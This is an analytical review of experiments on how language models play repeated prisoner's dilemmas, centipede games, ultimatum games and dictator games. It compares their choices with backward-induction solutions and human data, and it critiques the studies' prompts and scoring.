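Affonso links Gemini's pattern to a 1982 paper by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, which applies the chain-store solution to the prisoner's dilemma. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other plays tit-for-tat, both may cooperate until near the end so that the other keeps thinking so. Gemini's behaviour is compatible with this, and its written reasoning shifted in round ten from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to words such as "defect". But a model that only inferred from nine rounds of play that its opponent returns cooperation would behave the same way, without considering its own reputation.

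GPT-5 Nano's play is the closest to the equilibrium but the hardest to interpret, because a player would defect every time whether it had worked backward through all ten rounds or treated each round as the only one. GPT-5 Nano's written explanations used the word "equilibrium" three times as often as those of Opus 4.6, which suggests that it recognised the game. A version with no known last round would help to separate the two possibilities. If GPT-5 Nano still defected in every round, the known end was probably not the reason it defected in the original game.

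### Cooperating at the end

Opus 4.6's cooperation in round ten is also ambiguous, partly because Affonso's figures combine ten "cooperation games", including the prisoner's dilemma. In two of these games, defection is not always the better choice, even in the last round. In his commons game, each player takes up to 50 units from a shared stock, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. A player who expects the other to take 50 should take only 20. In the El Farol bar game, going out is worse than staying at home if more than 60% of the players go. Restraint in these two games can be self-interested, so the prediction of zero cooperation doesn't apply to all ten games.

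Pooling probably doesn't explain the whole result. If Opus 4.6 played each of the 13 strategies once in each of Affonso's four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, then 52 of its 72 games were prisoner's dilemmas. Even if it had cooperated at the end of all 20 other games, it would also have cooperated at the end of 21 prisoner's dilemmas, or about 40%.

Opus may simply have been copying its opponent. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, which is very close to tit-for-tat. A player using tit-for-tat to the end would not change its behavior in round ten, and Opus's behavior barely changed. Such a player gives up few points, since cooperating to the end against tit-for-tat earns 30 points instead of 32.

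The experiment can't show why Opus kept to this rule in the last round. The sample prompt in the paper includes the payoffs and a request for a choice, but no goal. Affonso planned versions with explicit goals but did not run them on a large scale. He also ran Opus 4.6 without its extended thinking mode, and he acknowledges that the model may not have been inclined to apply backward induction. Its frequent references to fairness are consistent with it valuing cooperation, but they don't establish that this is why it kept to the rule.

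A lack of ability is the least likely explanation. The last step requires comparing two pairs of small numbers, and GPT-4.1, an older model, acted on that comparison. Cooperation also doesn't change consistently with ability from one generation to the next. In Affonso's pooled games, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

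Comparisons between the cheaper and the frontier models need particular care because their opponents differed. Affonso suggests that cooperation increases with capability among Claude models, since Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time and Opus 4.6 71.5%. But Haiku's opponents had cooperated in only half of the rounds it was responding to, compared with 72% for Opus. If Haiku had responded the same way to the mix of moves Opus faced, it would have cooperated about half the time, so the difference in opponents probably explains some of the gap.

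### Responding to the type of ending but not to its approach

Some models respond to how a prompt describes a game's length but not to the last round itself. Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026) tested this with Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024. The models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, so all were much less capable than the frontier models in Affonso's survey.

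Teo used a public goods game with four players. In each of ten rounds, every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so the group receives 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. Each player earns 32 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. With a known last round, backward induction leads to zero contributions throughout. People usually start by contributing about half of their tokens and gradually give less. In the human data Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. For models of every size, the average contribution rose slightly.

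Teo then changed only the description of the game's length. In one version the game lasted ten rounds, and in another it continued after each round with 80% probability. This should affect play, because full cooperation can be an equilibrium in the open-ended version but not in the ten-round version. A player who stops contributing when everyone else gives everything gains 12 tokens in that round. If the others respond by giving nothing from then on, the player loses 12 tokens in every later round, and the open-ended version has four later rounds on average.

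The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended version. This was the right direction, and the model was not simply responding to a longer game, because the open-ended version lasts only five rounds on average. The smaller models contributed about the same in both versions.

However, when the 32B model was also told that the current round was the last, it still contributed its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. Teo concludes that the model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation but did not reason from its position in the game.

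This is a reasonable reading of the larger model's behaviour, but the experiment does not isolate backward induction. Keeping all the tokens in the last round requires only a comparison of 1 with 0.4, so a model that still contributes either hasn't made that comparison or isn't trying to maximise its own tokens. The neutral prompt included no instruction to maximise them, and it required a response with only a number, so the model could not write out its reasoning. Teo cites Affonso's results to suggest that the ability to defect at the end may appear in larger models. But Claude Opus 4.6 also kept cooperating in the last round, so size alone is not a good explanation.

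An earlier experiment gives stronger evidence that the wording of a game can matter more than its actual length. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), six models played prisoner's dilemmas that were described in two ways. Some games lasted a fixed one, two or four rounds. Others continued after each round with a stated probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives the same average lengths.

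A one-round game is equivalent to a game with no chance of continuing after the first round. Human players cooperated at similar rates in the two, 10.3% and 9.2%. The models cooperated 16.2% of the time in the one-round game and 33.3% when the prompt gave a continuation probability of zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 37.5% to 100%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used extended thinking, went from 25% to 62.5%. Each of these figures is based on about 32 choices, but the changes are too large to be noise. Mentioning continuation seems to have prompted cooperation even when the stated probability was zero.

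The reasoning-trained models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always defected in the fixed-length games, where their highest cooperation rates were 3.1% and 1.6%. As with GPT-5 Nano, their play matches the equilibrium but doesn't show how they arrived at it. But R1 cooperated 36.6% of the time in Affonso's pooled games, and its rate stayed roughly flat over the ten rounds. The games, prompts and opponents differed, so R1's near-total defection in one experiment doesn't reliably predict how it will play in another.

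By contrast, players can't use backward induction from a final round if they don't know which round is last. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 immediately. If the other player then defects for good, the first player loses 2 in every later round. Mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if the players expect at least one more round on average, which means the probability of continuing after each round must be at least one half.

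Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used these payoffs and told the models to maximise their total score. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85.2% of the time and GPT-4o mini 87.6%. When that chance rose to 75%, which is too high to sustain mutual cooperation, Gemini's rate fell to 2.2%, close to the full drop that the payoffs justify, while GPT-4o mini's rate rose to 95.7% when it should have fallen. Each condition was a single tournament. Because the models never knew which round would be the last, they could do well by weighing the chance of future rounds, without reasoning backward from a known end.

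### The wrong equilibrium and the missing answers

Scoring errors can make a model look more or less strategic than it is. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* corrects two such errors in the first release of its own repeated prisoner's dilemma, which seven models played in February 2026.

Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt showed only the current round number, not the total. The models therefore had no known end to reason back from, and cooperation was an equilibrium strategy if they thought another round was likely enough. The original analysis compared their cooperation with the equilibrium for a known last round, which is to defect throughout. The corrected version treats the cooperation as a finding about behaviour and no longer counts it as a departure from rational play.

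The other error was recording empty answers as defections. It mostly affected Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning-trained model that often reached the limit of 1,024 tokens per response. Of the model's 1,920 recorded moves, 1,498 (78%) were empty answers.

These false defections distorted the results. Kimi K2 appeared to time its defections skilfully and dominate six cooperative opponents, when most of the time it had not answered. Those opponents looked weaker than they were because they had lost points to its false defections. The overall cooperation rate also seemed to fall to 76% as the games went on, much as it would if the models were beginning to anticipate the end. Among valid answers, cooperation fell only from 94.5% in the first two rounds to 89.5% in rounds 11 to 15.

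This mistake would be even more misleading in a game with a known last round. Defection is the equilibrium move there, so a model that never answered would get a perfect score for backward induction. Something very similar happened in an auction that the same researchers used as a control, where the program replaced missing bids with the equilibrium bid. This made Kimi K2 look perfectly calibrated, although 88.8% of its answers were unusable. Affonso avoided this problem by leaving out answers that his program could not read, which he reports made up less than 1% of the total for every model.

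## The centipede game: taking at once or passing

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass, which enlarges the pot and gives the other player the same choice. Robert Rosenthal introduced the game in 1981, in a paper that also dealt with the chain-store paradox. The game calls for the same backward reasoning as the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. By that reasoning, the first player should take at once, even when both players would earn several times as much by passing for a while.

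### Solving a six-node version

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), Saponara, Abels and colleagues tested eight language models on the game below in October 2026. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. The player who takes gets 75% of the pot.

| Node | Player to move | Payoffs after a take (A, B) | Mover's payoff from taking | Mover's payoff from passing if the other player then takes |
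|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (30, 10) | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | B | (20, 60) | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | A | (90, 30) | 90 | 40 |
| 4 | B | (40, 120) | 120 | 50 |
| 5 | A | (150, 50) | 150 | 60 |
| 6 | B | (60, 180) | 180 | – |

The game has two versions, which differ only in what happens if B passes at node 6. Both players get nothing in one version and 140 each in the other.

At node 6, B gets 180 by taking and 0 or 140 by passing, depending on the version, so B takes in both. A therefore expects 60 from passing at node 5 and takes 150 instead. B anticipates this and takes 120 at node 4 rather than passing and getting 50. By the same reasoning, A takes 90 over 40 at node 3, B takes 60 over 30 at node 2, and A takes 30 over 20 at node 1. The only subgame perfect equilibrium of either version is to take at every node, so the game ends immediately with 30 points for A and 10 for B. If both had passed once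 and A had then taken, A would have received 90 points and B 30.

*Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) notes that play also ends at the first node in every Nash equilibrium of the centipede game. If play ended any later, the last player to pass would have done better by taking. Unlike in the entry game, an empty threat can't sustain a different outcome.

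The result looks stranger in longer games. In Rasmusen (2009), *The Centipede Game*, two players push plates of gold coins back and forth for up to 100 rounds. They could finish with about 100 coins each, but under backward induction the first player gets one coin and the second gets none.

### What people do

*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) reported the first experiment on the game. In the four-node version, A could start by taking 40 cents and leaving B 10. Each pass doubled the two amounts and switched the larger one to the other player, so a player who took at a later node got 80 cents, $1.60 or $3.20. If B passed at the last node, B got $1.60 and A got $6.40.

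The players were students at Caltech and Pasadena Community College, who each played nine or ten times and never met the same opponent twice. Ho and Su (2010), in *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games*, give the share of four-node games that ended at each node:

| Players | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Nobody took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech (100 games) | 6% | 43% | 28% | 14% | 9% |
| Pasadena (181 games) | 8% | 31% | 42% | 16% | 3% |

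According to the teaching site EconPort, the first player took at once in 7% of the four-node games, 1% of the six-node games and 15% of the higher-stakes games.

People moved towards the equilibrium with practice, but slowly. In the first round of the four-node game, no games ended at node 1 and 28% ended at node 2. In the last round, 10% ended at node 1 and 48% at node 2. Westveld and Hoff (2018), in *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game*, estimate that games ended about 0.07 of a node earlier with each repetition. They shuffled the order of the games 1,000 times and never got a trend as steep, so chance is an unlikely explanation. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) reports that people moved towards the equilibrium somewhat faster.

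### When passing pays

Consider a player who passes, meaning to take on their next turn. Let *t* be the payoff from taking now, *s* the payoff if the opponent takes next, and *u* the payoff if the opponent passes. If the opponent passes with probability *p*, passing pays when (1 − *p*)*s* + *pu* is more than *t*, or

*p* > (*t* − *s*) / (*u* − *s*).

At the first node of McKelvey and Palfrey's game, passing has a higher expected payoff than taking if the other player's chance of passing next is above (0.40 − 0.20) / (1.60 − 0.20), or 1/7. The threshold is the same at nodes 2 and 3 because the payoffs double at each node.

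The students passed far more often than that. With the table's two groups combined, B passed about 62% of the time at node 2, A about 36% at node 3 and B about 25% at node 4. For A at node 3, passing was worth 0.75 × $0.80 + 0.25 × $6.40 = $2.20 on average, compared with $1.60 for taking. A player who cared only about money and knew these figures would have passed at each of the first three nodes, and would have earned less on average by following the textbook solution.

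The passes at node 4 need a different explanation, because B had no later move. By passing, B gave up $1.60 and raised A's payoff by $5.60, which looks like generosity, though some players may have been careless.

McKelvey and Palfrey proposed that players allow for a small chance of facing an altruist who always passes, much as entrants in the chain-store game allow for a "tough" incumbent. Ho and Su argue that no single share of altruists fits both the four-node and six-node results. They prefer a level-*k* account in which a level-0 player always passes and higher levels take progressively earlier. They estimate that 27% of the Caltech students are at level 1, 35% at level 2, 23% at level 3 and the rest at higher levels. The model still needs an error rate of about 29%.

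Ho and Su also reject fairness as an explanation, because players who all dislike inequality to the same degree would either take at once or pass to the end. This is a weak argument against fairness in general, since real players have different preferences and can't see one another's. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* provides better evidence. In its games, passing did not enlarge the total and the equilibrium was also the fair outcome. People still often didn't play the equilibrium, so generosity can't fully explain why they depart from it.

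In the six-node game given to the language models, the thresholds rise from 1/7 at node 1 to 1/3 at node 2, 5/11 at node 3 and 7/13 at node 4. At node 5, A gets 150 by taking and at most 60 or 140 by passing, depending on the version, so a player that only wants points for itself has no reason to pass, whatever it believes about B. A pass at nodes 1 to 4 may therefore be a sensible bet, but a pass at node 5 or 6 must have another cause, such as concern for the other player or a mistake.

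### The dispute over backward induction

These calculations take the chance of a pass as given. Theorists disagree about whether players who believe each other rational could ever have reason to expect a pass.

In the solution, B takes at node 2 because A would take at node 3. But B moves at node 2 only if A has already passed, and a rational A would not pass, by the same argument. So B has just seen the assumption of common rationality fail. A may have made a mistake, be generous, or doubt that B is rational. If B now thinks the chance that A will pass again is above 1/3, B should pass too. And if A can foresee this, passing at node 1 may be rational. The economist Philip Reny made this objection in 1992, and *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists him among several theorists who have treated the game as a paradox of backward induction.

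Broome and Rabinowicz (1999), in *Backwards induction in the centipede game*, maintain that the backward induction argument is valid for this game and that the game will end at the first move. The argument can be rebuilt on the weaker assumption that the players start with a common belief in each other's rationality and keep it as long as nobody makes an irrational move.

Rational moves alone cannot lead to node 6, because B would take there, which makes A's pass at node 5 irrational. The same reasoning rules out a rational pass at node 4, then at node 3, then at node 2. A's pass at node 1 cannot be rational either. If it were, B would still believe that A is rational and would take at node 2, leaving A with 20 instead of the 30 from taking at node 1.

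So taking follows from the assumption, but real players may not satisfy it. If A thinks that a surprising pass would confuse B into passing as well, the assumption fails from the start. McKelvey and Palfrey's students did not satisfy it, and a prompt that only lists payoffs gives a language model no reason to think that its opponent does. An early pass by a model is therefore an error only if the prompt states the assumption and tells the model to maximise its own points.

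### Asking for a choice at every node

Watching play doesn't show what players would do at the nodes after the first take. If players had a 50% chance of taking at every node, only one game in 32 would reach node 6. Yet node 6 is one of the most informative nodes, because the player there doesn't have to guess what anyone will do next.

The alternative is the strategy method, which Selten pioneered in 1967. Players state in advance what they would do at each of their nodes or, in a reduced form, name only the first node at which they would take. In standard theory, both forms are equivalent to ordinary play because they leave the equilibrium outcomes unchanged.

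People do not always treat these methods as equivalent. Hu and colleagues cite a 2011 survey of 29 comparisons across many games, in which 16 found no difference, four found one and nine gave mixed results. They had the same participants play six centipede games under all three methods. People took later under the reduced method than under the other two. The full method differed significantly from ordinary play in only one game. An earlier experiment by García-Pola and colleagues (2020) had likewise found that people took earlier in ordinary play in three of four games.

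Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of options. A player who chooses at random at each node takes at the first opportunity half the time. With three nodes per player, the reduced method offers four plans: take at the first, second or third opportunity, or never. A player who picks one of these plans at random takes at the first opportunity only a quarter of the time. So a player who expects some opponents to choose more or less at random has more reason to pass under the reduced method. This is a reason for tests of language models to ask about each node separately rather than ask "when would you take?"

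### Eight models, node by node

Saponara and colleagues asked about each node in a separate prompt. Each prompt listed all the payoffs, specified which player the model was, and stated that both players had passed at every earlier node. The researchers labeled the actions X and Y and required a one-letter answer. They turned off reasoning and read the probability of taking from the model's first-token probabilities. In one wording, they asked the model for the choice it most preferred as a participant, and in another, they asked it to predict a human participant's choice.

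They describe these patterns of play:

| Model | Version ending in nothing | Version ending in an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 31B | Took almost every time at most nodes | Same |
| GPT-5.4 | Took every time from node 3 onward | Same |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B | Less likely to take at node 4 | Less likely to take at nodes 4 and 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | Probability of taking rose sharply only in the second half | Always passed |

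The choice of model mattered much more than the ending or the wording. In an earlier experiment with people, by contrast, the prospect of an equal split prompted players to go beyond self-interest (164 people played one version and 162 the other).

The models that nearly always took are closest to the solution, but a model that takes any sum immediately available would make the same choices. The prompt listed the payoffs for taking beside that option, while passing usually led only to another node.

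Two of these models, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, also did badly on a comprehension test. They and GPT-5.4 Mini each had less than a 23% chance of getting every question right, while most of the other models exceeded 97%. GPT-5.4 Nano almost always missed a question about what B receives if B passes at node 2 and A then takes. The answer is 30, which B needs to compare with 60 when deciding whether to pass. GPT-5.4 Nano therefore probably did not reach its near-perfect play by backward induction.

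A plausible explanation for GPT-5.4's play is that it sought points for itself and put the chance of the other player passing at around 40%. Such a player should pass at nodes 1 and 2 and take from node 3 onward, because 40% is above the 1/3 threshold at node 2 and below the 5/11 threshold at node 3. The experiment did not elicit the model's beliefs, so other explanations are possible.

In the version that ends in nothing, GPT-5.1 behaved roughly like a player seeking its largest payoff, who would pass at nodes 1 to 4, then take 150 at node 5 as A or 180 at node 6 as B. Such a player would do the same in the equal-split version, but there GPT-5.1 passed at every node. At node 6 it gave up 180 points for 140, which raised the other player's payoff from 60 to 140. No belief about the opponent can explain this, and miscalculation is unlikely because the choice only required comparing two printed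 numbers. GPT-5.1 may have given weight to the other player's points or to equality. Neither would be a mistake, since the prompt did not tell it to maximise its own points.

Saponara and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 may cooperate less because OpenAI corrected for sycophancy, the tendency of models to give users the answers they seem to want. Their experiment doesn't test this, and many other changes in training could have had the same effect.

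The history in the prompts may also have influenced the answers. From node 3 onward, each prompt included an earlier pass by the model, even if the model would never have passed. A model might then keep passing to be consistent. From node 2 onward, each prompt also included a pass by the opponent, which is reasonable evidence that the opponent will pass again. Asking for a complete plan in a single prompt would be a useful check.

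The models had to answer immediately, so the results are also a poor guide to what they can work out when allowed to reason. Saponara and colleagues could include only models that let them suppress reasoning and see token probabilities. Solving the game from node 1 takes six successive comparisons, and people rarely ask a 2026 model to do that without letting it reason first.

### Telling a model how much to value the other player

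Social value orientation (SVO) measures how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. In the standard test, the person chooses from six sets of ways to divide points between themselves and someone else. Their score is the angle arctan((other − 50) / (self − 50)), where "other" and "self" are the average amounts they chose for each. People between about −12° and 22° count as individualists, and those between 22° and 57° as prosocial.

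A player that cares about the other side can reason backward perfectly and still pass. Suppose both players value a point for the other at *w* of their own points, with *w* between 0 and 1, and both know this. At node 1, taking is worth 30 + 10*w* to A. If B would take next, passing is worth 20 + 60*w*, which is better once *w* exceeds 1/5. Solving the whole tree this way gives the following outcomes:

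| Weight *w* on the other player's points | Version ending in nothing | Version ending in an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/5 | A takes at node 1 | A takes at node 1 |
| 1/5 to 3/7 | B takes at node 2 | B takes at node 2 |
| 3/7 to 1/2 | A takes at node 3 | A takes at node 3 |
| 1/2 to 5/9 | A takes at node 3 | Both pass to the end |
| 5/9 to 7/11 | B takes at node 4 | Both pass to the end |
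| 7/11 to 9/13 | A takes at node 5 | Both pass to the end |
| Above 9/13 | B takes at node 6 | Both pass to the end |

GPT-5.1 always passes in the equal-split version, which is therefore the correct solution for two players who each value the other's points more than half as much as their own.

Saponara and colleagues gave each model the six answers of a real participant, along with the resulting angle and label, and told it to act accordingly (or, in the prediction wording, that the participant would). They repeated this for 56 profiles and weighted the results by how common each profile was among people. Their published regression coefficients, which pool all the models and both wordings, imply these probabilities of taking for an individualist at 8° and a prosocial player at 37°, two of the commonest values in the human sample:

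| Node | Ends in nothing, 8° | Ends in nothing, 37° | Equal split, 8° | Equal split, 37° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 85% | 76% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

The prosocial profile makes taking less likely everywhere except at node 6 of the version that ends in nothing, where passing would hurt both players. The models' choices therefore roughly matched what the profiles implied.

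But they did not solve the game for those profiles. At node 6 of the equal-split version, an individualist should clearly prefer 180 points to 140, but the fitted probability of taking is only 54%, even though the choice requires no lookahead beyond the current move. The probability may be low partly because models that failed the comprehension test were included, and partly because the wording asked for predictions about people, who do sometimes pass there.

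The profiles made the models' choices more like people's. The average gap between the models' probabilities of taking and people's fell from 0.46 to 0.28 in the equal-split version and from 0.32 to 0.24 in the other. Even so, in the version that ends in nothing, only Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini matched people better than a program that had a 50% chance of taking at every node.

Saponara and colleagues also gave the SVO test to the models without any profile. The scores did not predict how the models played, and they changed with the wording and the order of the options. GPT-5.4 looked self-interested when choosing for itself and prosocial when predicting a participant's choice. So a model's own score is a poor basis for explaining why it passed.

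### Affonso's six-node and ten-node games

Affonso included six-node and ten-node centipede games in his survey of 25 models. He measured "backward induction compliance" as the fraction of centipede rounds in which the model takes at the first node, as the equilibrium predicts. He did not publish separate rates for the two lengths, only an overall strategic-depth score for each model. These scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.90.

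Compliance is a crude measure because it does not distinguish a model that passes once from one that passes to the end, and a coin toss at the first node scores 50%. It can also penalise good play. The nine frontier models Affonso tested played only against fixed strategies, and the best reply to a strategy that always passes is to wait before taking. Against that strategy, with the payoffs used by Saponara and colleagues, player A would earn 150 by taking at node 5 but 30 by complying fully and taking at once.

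The strategic-depth category also contains a faulty version of the 11–20 game. As Affonso describes it, both players receive what they request if the requests add up to 20 or less, which is impossible because each player must request at least 11. Otherwise, the lower request wins and a tie is split. He gives the equilibrium as 15 each, but a player who switched to 14 would win outright. If this game counts toward the overall score, that score is even less reliable.

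Affonso also compared models with and without long written reasoning. Reasoning raised the strategic-depth score in all three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. He attributes the higher scores to both the beauty contest and the centipede game. This fits the expectation that written reasoning extends lookahead, but a model may also take at the first node more often because it has become more confident that its opponent would take at the second.

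## Ultimatum and pirate games: offers made under a threat of rejection

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A proposer who offers 40% may want to be kind or may be afraid of rejection, just as a player who passes in the centipede game may be generous or may expect the other player to pass too. Researchers can separate the proposer's motives by removing the responder's right to reject and seeing how much the proposer still gives.

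### When a threat to reject is credible

Suppose the players divide 100 tokens. A responder who wants only tokens prefers 1 to none, so a threat to reject 1 is empty and the proposer should offer 1, which is also the solution Affonso gives for the version in his survey. (An offer of 0 leaves the responder indifferent, so offering 0 to a responder who accepts it is a second subgame perfect equilibrium.)

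As in the entry game, empty threats can sustain other Nash equilibria. For example, if the responder plans to reject anything below 40, the proposer's best reply is to offer 40. Any division can be an equilibrium this way.

In one common model, a responder who resents unfairness loses α tokens' worth of satisfaction for every token by which the other player ends up ahead. An offer of *x*, below 50, is then worth *x* − α(100 − 2*x*), and rejection is worth 0, so the responder rejects anything below 100α / (1 + 2α). With α = 0.5, that is 25 tokens. The threat to reject 20 is now credible, and a proposer who knows this and uses backward induction will offer at least 25.

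Real proposers don't know α. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) reports that in experiments with people, responders often reject offers below 20% and proposers offer around 40% on average. If people are certain to accept 40 of 100 tokens, offering 40 leaves the proposer with 60. Offering 1 leaves 99 if it is accepted, so it is the better offer only if the chance of acceptance is above 60/99, or about 61%. A model that offers 40 may therefore be maximizing only its own tokens, based on a sound prediction about people.

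*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (Guo, 2023) reports a November 2023 experiment in which pairs of GPT-4 players divided $100 in each of five rounds. The prompt told each player to maximise payoffs and think strategically, and described it as either selfish or concerned with fairness. Selfish proposers offered about $30 on average and fair ones about $40. Both amounts are far above the textbook solution, but offers alone are hard to interpret, because a selfish player that expects small offers to be rejected could well offer $30.

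With five rounds, a responder may also reject one offer to get a better one later. When both players were selfish, proposers raised their offers by about $6 after a rejection and cut them by about $4 after an acceptance. If that $10 difference lasted, rejecting $29 in the first round would add about $40 to the responder's earnings over the other four. But rejections peaked in the third round, when rejecting an offer would add only about $20. If both players are known to want only money, backward induction from the last round rules out such rejections.

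### Comparing an offer with a gift

In the dictator game, the proposer divides the money and the recipient must accept the split. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes this as a pure measure of concern for others, because the recipient can't retaliate. People typically give 20% to 30%. If a proposer gives 25 tokens as a dictator and offers 40 in the ultimatum game, the extra 15 are a response to the threat of rejection.

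Adding the threat of rejection should never lower the offer of a player with fixed preferences about who gets how much. Suppose such a player would choose to give 30 in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, offering 20 is no better than offering 30, because the player likes that division less and the responder is no more likely to accept it. The argument fails only if the player's preferences change with the rules, for instance because it feels more responsible for someone who can't refuse.

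Polachek and colleagues made this comparison by querying ten models between February 2025 and January 2026. The stakes ran from 20 to 200,000 rupees. All but the largest came from a 2011 experiment in villages in north-east India, where 20,000 rupees was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. They collected 150 answers from each model for each combination of game, stake and starting wealth.

The table gives average shares for the four stakes that people also played, counting each stake equally.

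| Model | Gift in the dictator game | Offer in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% |

(Two of the labels may be wrong, because the paper's list of model identifiers gives GPT-5 for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 for Opus 4.1.)

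Only the first five models offered more under threat of rejection, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not do so at the highest stake. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five do not understand the strategic side of the game. The data support only the weaker conclusion that those five responded oddly to the change of rules. Two of them, Kimi K1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, made offers close to the textbook solution. Kimi K1.5 offered almost exactly one rupee when the stake was 20 or 200 rupees, and about 0.5% of the money on average when it was 20,000. Its behaviour was strange in the dictator game, where it gave away more than a third of the money to a recipient who could not reject the offer.

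The prompts probably explain some of this. The 2011 instructions, which Polachek and colleagues reused, spell out the backward induction by explaining that a responder who wants to earn as much as possible should accept any positive offer, and that a proposer facing such a responder should offer the minimum. A model that offers one rupee may just be following this advice. The dictator prompt also recommends the minimum, but in fewer words. Both prompts tell the model to answer as if it were human and to give only a number, which stops ordinary models from working through the problem in writing.

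Those instructions also explain why the human baseline is unusually low, at 19%. The 2011 researchers wanted small offers so that they could see how responders reacted. A model that offers 38% therefore offers twice as much as people who read the same text, but about the average for ultimatum games in general.

Adding a second request to respond like a human, just before the answer, raised offers by an estimated 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5 and 21 for Opus 4.1, but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 7. Such large shifts suggest that these offers depend heavily on how the model interprets the question. Capability poorly explains which models passed the test, since GPT-3.5 Turbo passed and the much stronger Sonnet 4.5 did not, though even Sonnet gave 20% and offered 40% when the stake was 2,000 rupees.

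DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the textbook solution in both the dictator and ultimatum games. It gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. In two published samples of its reasoning about how to split 20 rupees, it derived one rupee as the theoretical answer, noted that people often reject less than 20%, and settled on 5 rupees. Those two offers seem to be based on predictions of how people would respond, drawn from published experiments.

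Higher stakes should make some threats to reject less credible. Someone might turn down 2 rupees out of 20 to punish an insulting offer, but in the 2011 experiment, turning down 2,000 out of 20,000 meant losing about 160 hours' wages. Human proposers offered 24% at the lowest stake and 12% at the highest, although only 24 played for the highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell steadily as the stakes rose, from 6% to nothing. The other models may not have accounted for how much the responder would lose by rejecting, or may have followed a fairness norm at every stake.

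### Three modes, and the money left on the table

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, February 2026) describes three ways models play the ultimatum game. In "Spock mode", a model keeps nearly everything as proposer and accepts nearly anything as responder. In "human mode", it makes fair offers and rejects low ones. In "altruistic mode", it gives away well over half.

They tested six models, most of them small or old, with $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 to divide. A model either played for itself or advised a user, and its opponent was either a person or another AI. These are the average offers, and the average minimums the models would accept as responders:

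| Model | Average offer | Average minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

A single model's offers could change greatly with its role, which the averages do not show. When Llama 3.3 70B played for itself against another AI, it gave away more than 90%. When it advised a user facing an AI, it suggested giving less than 10%. The model could evidently suggest a selfish offer, so its generosity when playing for itself was probably not a calculation error. The prompt did not tell it to maximise its share.

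Some altruistic offers involve bad reasoning. Mistral advised one user to keep $1 and give an AI $9, to maximise the chance of getting something. But for a user who wants money, an even split is better on average than a certain $1 if its chance of acceptance is above 20%. Other explanations misused game theory, for instance by calling the game zero-sum. Araujo and Uhlig also count the claim that an altruistic split is a Nash equilibrium as an error. Such a split can be one if the responder plans to reject anything less, but it isn't subgame perfect if both players want only money.

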